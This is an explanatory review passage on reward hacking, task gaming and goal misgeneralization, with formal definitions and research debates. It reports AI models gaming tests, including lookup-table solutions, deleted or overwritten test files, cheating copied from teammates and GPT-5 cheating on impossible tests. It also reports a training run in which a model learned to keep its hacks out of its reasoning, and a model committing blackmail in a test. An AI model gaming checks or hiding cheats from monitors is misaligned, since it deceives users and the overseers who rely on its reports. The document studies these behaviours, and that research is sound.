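A model might also learn to cheat from another model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Gemini trained only to imitate example answers, many of them written by a "teacher" model. Its odd traits included confusion about the date and a tendency to commit blackmail in one contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed these two traits, but leaving the prompts out of training didn't. Engels and Nanda weren't studying cheating, but if it spreads in the same way, a model could cheat because a flawed reward shaped its teacher, even if its own training never rewarded cheating.

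Persistence may also explain the cheating. A correct reward for solving hard problems favours models that keep trying, and these models may cheat once they run out of honest options. The large effect of letting GPT-5 and o3 ask for help fits this explanation. It would also fit METR's if asking for help replaced cheating as the easiest way to finish.

A model's cheating rate depends on what it sees other agents do as well as on its training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. 94% of them cheated if the record marked the teammate's cheat as accepted, and 34% did even after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

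The effect carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. The experiments didn't retrain the models, so seeing an accepted cheat was enough to double the rate. Tests on agents working alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often the same models cheat in a team.

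Finding out whether training rewarded the cheating requires searching the training runs for cheats and checking what reward they earned, which normally only the developer can do. A cheating rate measured by an outsider is good evidence of what a model does under the tested conditions, but it can't show whether the cheating comes from a specification gap or a learning gap.

### Cheats that disappear from the reasoning

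Many detection methods rely partly on what a model writes while it works. METR found this useful in 2025, when o3 described its cheats quite openly in its reasoning. But METR warned that if developers penalized the cheating they could detect, models might learn to cheat in ways that were harder to notice.

A year later Google reported an accidental example. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common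 in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model began with 100 hacks in some fixed number of runs, and that the hacks themselves also increased by 26%. The figures then work out as follows:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

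The model was getting worse, but it would have seemed to be improving to anyone who counted only the hacks it mentioned, which fell by about 10%, or hacking-related words, which fell by 61%.

In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. Beigi and colleagues' model often left out exploits that it could explain when asked. A count based on actions, such as the pass rate on impossible tests, would have included the hacks that the reasoning left out.

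## Where the same words name different measurements

Each of the main experiments compares what a model should have done with what it did, but researchers have chosen very different things for the two sides of the comparison:

| Experiment | Stand-in for the intended goal | Training reward | Evidence about the learned goal | What separated them | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, games | The training reward | Reaching a coin, cheese or line, or opening chests | Where the agent went | A change in the target's place or look | Gem chosen over line in 89% of trials |
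| *Goal Misgeneralization*, five examples | The training feedback | Game points, worked examples or human rankings | Behaviour that fits another goal | Longer episodes, a misleading partner, new prompts | No overall figure |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, mazes | The training reward | Reaching cheese or opening chests | Score on a proxy goal they wrote | Levels where the goals conflict | Ordinary training needed about 1% or 10% of such levels |
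| Brown and Young, pairs of objects | The training reward | Reaching one kind of object | Scores fitted to choices | New pairs of objects | 89.73% of held-out preferences predicted |
| Mini and colleagues, maze network | The training reward | Reaching cheese | Channels that track the cheese | Activations copied from other mazes | Move changed in 40% of cases, against 11% for the control |
| Marks and colleagues, word ratings | The training reward | Sentiment ratings | A probe | Nothing: they compared probe and ratings | Kendall's tau of 0.02 to 0.09 |
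| Gao and colleagues, reward models | A large reward model | Smaller reward models | None | More optimization | Gold score at each KL divergence |
| Yang and colleagues, rubrics | A stronger judge's grades | A cheaper judge's grades | None | More optimization | Gold score peaks at 31.2% while the proxy reaches 72% |
| Sahoo and colleagues, school maths | Exact answers | Three small reward models | None | More optimization | Cumulative gaps of 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 |
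| Beigi and colleagues, coding | Complete tests | Incomplete tests | Answers to questions, and activations | More optimization, then edits to activations | Hack rate near 65%; edits cut it by 26 points |
| Zhong and colleagues, impossible tests | Written instructions | Unknown | None | Tests that contradict the instructions | GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks |
| Gray Swan, agent tasks | A judgement of what the user wants | Unknown | None | Ordinary tasks with room to cheat | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |

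In the first six rows, the researchers treat the training reward as the intended goal, so any failure they find is a learning gap almost by definition. InstructGPT, one of the five DeepMind examples, may be an exception. Gao, Yang, Sahoo and their colleagues measure a specification gap, not what goal the model learned. Beigi and colleagues examine both the specification gap and the learning gap. Sahoo and colleagues and Gray Swan both call what they measure "reward hacking", although one number is a sum of differences between two scores and the other is a share of runs.

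### "Reward hacking" with and without a reward

Reward hacking in the narrow sense, or misspecified-reward exploitation, happens when training reinforces behaviour that the reward scores highly, though the developers would have preferred it not to. Nobody can diagnose this from behaviour alone, because it is a relation between a model, the reward that trained it and some better reward. Task gaming is easier to recognize, because an observer only has to know what the user asked for and what the model did.

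A 2026 argument for giving them separate names is that each can happen without the other. A reward model might overvalue flattery or the word "genuinely", and training would reinforce these habits even though neither is a way of cheating on a task. Models can also learn to cheat without any reward for cheating. If training rewarded cheating, developers can fix the tests, but if the model is desperate to look successful, it may help more to make it comfortable with admitting defeat. The dangers differ too. A model that games tasks subtly might do worse at safety research than at making models more capable, because success in safety research is harder to measure. A flawed reward could teach deception that tests for cheating would miss.

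The distinction nearly disappears for a model that pursues reward for its own sake. It has in effect made earning reward its task, and exploiting a flaw in the reward is a way to cheat at that task. Højmark and colleagues' results give some reason to take this possibility seriously.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the narrow sense. When people complained that OpenAI's o3 was "reward hacking" their code, he objected that a model in use receives no reward. o3 may have earned reward by cheating in training, or cheat-proof training may have made it ruthless about getting results, which led it to cheat later. Calling the behaviour reward hacking suggests the first explanation without evidence. Someone pointed out in reply that Anthropic had traced a similar habit in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking during its training. Byrnes became more sympathetic to that explanation of o3's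 cheating, but still thought it wrong to say that o3 had reward-hacked a customer's program.

Other replies favoured a broad term, because researchers need a word for behaviour that meets a stated objective in an unwanted way, whether the objective is a training reward, an evaluation or a prompt. One suggestion was to call all of this "specification gaming" and keep "reward hacking" for training. Byrnes answered with the example of a model that deletes the tests after a user asks it to debug code without cheating. He argued that the model has disobeyed the specification, not gamed it. His opponent agreed, but would call deleting the tests gaming if the user had only asked for them to pass. By this standard, the same edit to a test file would be specification gaming under one of Zhong and colleagues' prompts and disobedience under another.

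Recent papers don't agree on what "reward hacking" means. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term only for training and calls the rest "deployment-time specification gaming", though it allows that the first may often cause the second. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports how often five released models "reward hack" in games, where the rate mostly rose with difficulty, but does not report what their developers rewarded. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of test cases from eleven datasets, applies the term to behavior ranging from rewriting a grading function to padding a recommendation letter with superlatives. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats overoptimization as one measurable form of reward hacking.

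### Skalse and colleagues: rewards that could disagree

Even the narrow sense leaves open how bad the outcome has to be. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. (The conference version has the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which gives some idea of how interchangeable the words are.) Their definition applies to a pair of rewards, not to a model. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π earns under the two. The pair is *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

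J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement under one reward and a decline under the other.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply picks a set of rooms and cleans them, because no set that scores higher on this proxy is worth less to the owner.

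Once the robot can act at random, even this proxy is hackable, because a robot that is worth less to the owner can score higher on it. Suppose one robot always cleans just the kitchen, and another cleans the whole house one day in six and otherwise does nothing. The kitchen cleaner scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 a day to the owner. The occasional cleaner scores 2/6, or about 0.33, on the proxy and is worth 3/6, or 0.5, a day.

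The numbers come from a general argument. If two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions produces every level of quality in between. Any other policy is therefore as good as some mixture under each reward, though perhaps not the same mixture. Cleaning only the kitchen is as good as a mixture with a one-third share of the best policy under the owner's reward, but only as good as one with a zero share under the proxy. Whenever the shares differ, a mixture halfway between them (here one sixth) is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. Two unhackable rewards must therefore give every policy the same share, so they rank all policies identically.

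This version lets the robot choose a whole plan at random. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that randomize each action separately, and it still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. But when comparing finitely many policies, as with the robot that picks a set of rooms, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

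By this definition, practically every proxy reward in these experiments was hackable before training began, so the definition can't be used to identify which models hacked their rewards. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing reward can count as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though an agent is unlikely to find that solution while learning to wash dishes.

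### Laidlaw and colleagues: a correlation that breaks

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that allows for imperfect but reasonable proxies. They start from a *base policy*. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, explains it as the behaviour that the designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning it. The definition has two parts:

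- A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars drive like people, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Cars optimized for average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving but leaves the drivers behind them stuck. The true reward (in thousands) fell from −2.28 under the base policy to −57.38.

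The base policy also sets the threshold for failure, so this definition of reward hacking is narrower than overoptimization. In the invented best-of-n example given with Gao and colleagues' formulas, overoptimization begins after 147 answers, but reward hacking in this sense begins only after about 24 million answers, when the gold score drops below the initial model's.

The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the policy in situations where the correlation holds. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

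true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where each gain is measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) grows as the new policy spends more time in situations, and on actions, that were rare under the old one. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the proxy gain were only 0.5, the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

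Penalties for moving away from the base policy usually compare actions, as the KL penalty for language models does. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that such a penalty can miss harmful changes, because giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little but gradually takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the situations the policy reaches worked much better. The true reward (in thousands) with this penalty was −47.6, compared with −72.6 for the base policy, −599.0 without a penalty and −43.4 for training on the true reward.

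For a chatbot, their theory treats the two kinds of penalty as the same, so only the choice of formula, χ² or KL, matters. The gold score was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. These figures don't show whether stopping the unpenalized run early would have worked as well as a penalty. Gao and colleagues found that early stopping did work as well as their KL penalty.

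### A wrong concept or a mixture of drives

The term "goal misgeneralization" has caused a similar dispute. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argues that it merges two problems. An AI that seems to make people happy throughout its training might be pursuing a wrong concept of happiness, one that matches ours in ordinary cases but is also satisfied by keeping everyone drugged. Or it might never have pursued happiness at all, and have a jumble of drives that happened to balance out in the right behaviour during training. Greater capabilities or new surroundings would then upset the balance.

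To correct a wrong concept, developers would have to make the AI's concept match theirs even in extreme cases. If the AI had a mixture of drives, they would have to get it to care about one thing in the first place. Soares worries that people who merge the two problems will dismiss both because they expect a smarter AI to know what we mean by "happy". He agrees that it will know, but thinks the difficulty is getting it to pursue what we mean.

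A coauthor of the CoinRun paper replied that the AI that drugs people isn't a case of goal misgeneralization. If the reward was for making people happy, and drugged people count as happy, the AI still scores well on its training reward, so the reward was misspecified. Goal misgeneralization requires the AI to score low on its training reward in the new setting, and only the AI with a jumble of drives would qualify.

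The reply fits the CoinRun paper's definition, but not everyone else's. Ngo and colleagues, whose paper Soares was criticizing, say that a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one in a new situation. Their definition doesn't mention the training reward, so an AI that drugs people would fit it, provided it behaved well in training. The two definitions agree when the reward is correct, as in CoinRun, but can differ when it is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a flawed reward and an undesirable generalization can occur together.

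The CoinRun author also conceded that the definition has flaws. An agent's goals may concern things outside the game, which the game's reward function does not cover, and it is doubtful whether one can extend a reward function beyond the situations it was used in. He knew of no definition without similarly serious problems.

Soares's second objection is to the word "misgeneralization". Our ancestors never had a concept of genetic fitness, so people who use contraception aren't misgeneralizing one. Some would prefer "malgeneralization", because "misgeneralization" suggests that there was a natural, correct way to generalize. Byrnes thought "misgeneralization" was defensible, since programmers say their software "did the wrong thing" when they only mean it didn't do what they intended.

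The experiments give some support to the idea that agents, at least small ones, can learn mixed drives rather than a single wrong concept. Brown and Young's agents still preferred blue objects and diamonds after they had learned to seek red crosses. In Monster Gridworld, the agent trained on short episodes did not switch completely from apples to shields. *Goal Misgeneralization* places its behaviour between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters are around.

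### Ngo's three framings

Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* separates several questions that people confuse in these disputes. He first classifies misbehaviour by whether it would earn a high reward. He then refines this by asking whether the misbehaviour came mainly from incorrect rewards in training or from the way the model tends to generalize. One could try to measure this by estimating how many training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. This avoids having to score behaviour in the new situation with the old reward.

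In the second framing, Ngo defines a goal as a model's internal representation of some feature of outcomes, such as a captured flag, that closely tracks the model's estimate of how valuable those outcomes are. Under this definition, a model with no such representation is neither aligned nor misaligned.

The third is for models that keep learning while in use. If a little corrective feedback would quickly have changed the model's goal, Ngo blames the feedback for a bad outcome. If the goal persists despite a lot of correction, the cause must be earlier, either in the original training rewards or in a strong bias towards that goal. He doesn't say whether "quickly" means 10 updates or 100,000, and considers it a matter of degree.

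### One coding agent, several labels

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that recognizes prime numbers and includes a file of tests. The agent writes a function that looks up the tested numbers and gives the expected answers, and is useless for any others. This is task gaming, however the agent was trained. The other labels depend on its history:

| The agent's training | Reward hacking in the narrow sense? | Fault according to behaviour | Fault according to causes |
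|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests set the reward, and lookup tables often earned it | Yes | Reward | Reward |
| Visible tests set the reward, but the agent solved every training problem honestly | No | Reward, because a lookup table would earn full marks | Generalization, because it deserved every reward it received |
| Thorough hidden tests set the reward, so lookup tables did not pay | No | Goal, because a lookup table would earn little | Generalization |

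The middle row is hard to classify. The agent never used the reward's loophole in training, so training can't have reinforced its use. The CoinRun definition also excludes this agent, because its behaviour would earn a high training reward. An agent trained on hidden tests fits the CoinRun definition if its behaviour is goal-directed enough. The DeepMind definition also requires that the agent could have written a proper function.

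Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as a property of a pair of objectives, regardless of the agent. Passing the visible tests and writing working functions are a hackable pair, since an honest function with one small bug may fail a test that a lookup table passes. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the agent with a base policy, here the original model. Suppose that model wrote working functions for 40% of requests. If the trained agent does so for 50% and writes lookup tables for another 30%, it isn't reward hacking by their definition, despite the cheating, because the user is better off on average. It would be reward hacking if the agent wrote working functions for only 35%.

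Applying Soares's distinction means asking whether the agent thinks users want a lookup table. The answers o3 gave to METR's questions suggest that a model sometimes knows they don't. But an AI can have an accurate concept of what users want and still pursue something else, so such answers can't show which concept, if any, guides its behaviour.

If the agent had overwritten the test file instead, researchers would also disagree about how to classify this tampering with the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralization, and Ngo treats it as a separate category.

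### Disagreements that better words won't settle

Many of these disputes are about words. Byrnes and his critics could agree on everything that happened to o3 in training and still disagree about what to call its behaviour. The choice of label matters mainly because it can imply a claim about causes. Three other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms.

One question is whether a reward is defined outside training. In CoinRun, the reward is a few lines of code, so anyone can run them on a level with the coin on the left to find its value there. But one could also say that training supplied only a list of numbers, which "10 points for the coin" and "10 points for reaching the end" describe equally well. On this view, the agent that ran past the coin didn't fail by its training reward, because the reward never covered that case. With human feedback, there is no code to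 run, and the people who gave it might disagree about how to judge a new situation.

Definitions also differ on whether a goal must be represented inside the model. *Goal Misgeneralization* does not require it, whereas Ngo and colleagues focus on internally represented goals. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with one learned model that predicts the results of its actions and another that predicts the reward. It simulates many sequences of actions and refines the ones that score best. If the reward predictor is wrong, improving the other model could make matters worse, because the agent will plan more effectively for the wrong outcome. Researchers know where to look for the goal in such an agent and what they would have to correct. A CoinRun agent that runs right by reflex may have nothing comparable to correct, and there is less reason to expect it to find a new route to its "goal"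 when the usual one is blocked.

The disagreement over the remedy has the most practical consequences. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends revising the reward if it favours the wrong outcome and repairing the environment if the agent has escaped through a bug, but admits that the boundary is fuzzy. More varied training helps when the reward is right but there is too little evidence, as the longer episodes did in Monster Gridworld. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty instead holds the policy to familiar situations. It would do little for the mouse in the maze, because the world changes there while the policy stays the same.

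If a coding agent writes lookup tables, developers could compare the remedies by training one copy of the agent on the same problems with thorough hidden tests and another on a wider range of problems with the original reward. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, most of the model's hacking soon stopped under the gold reward, which suggests that the flawed reward was sustaining it, but they didn't try the flawed reward with more varied problems. If an agent's reward already came from hidden tests, improving the reward would help little, and developers would have to include problems where the tests are visible and a lookup table earns no reward.
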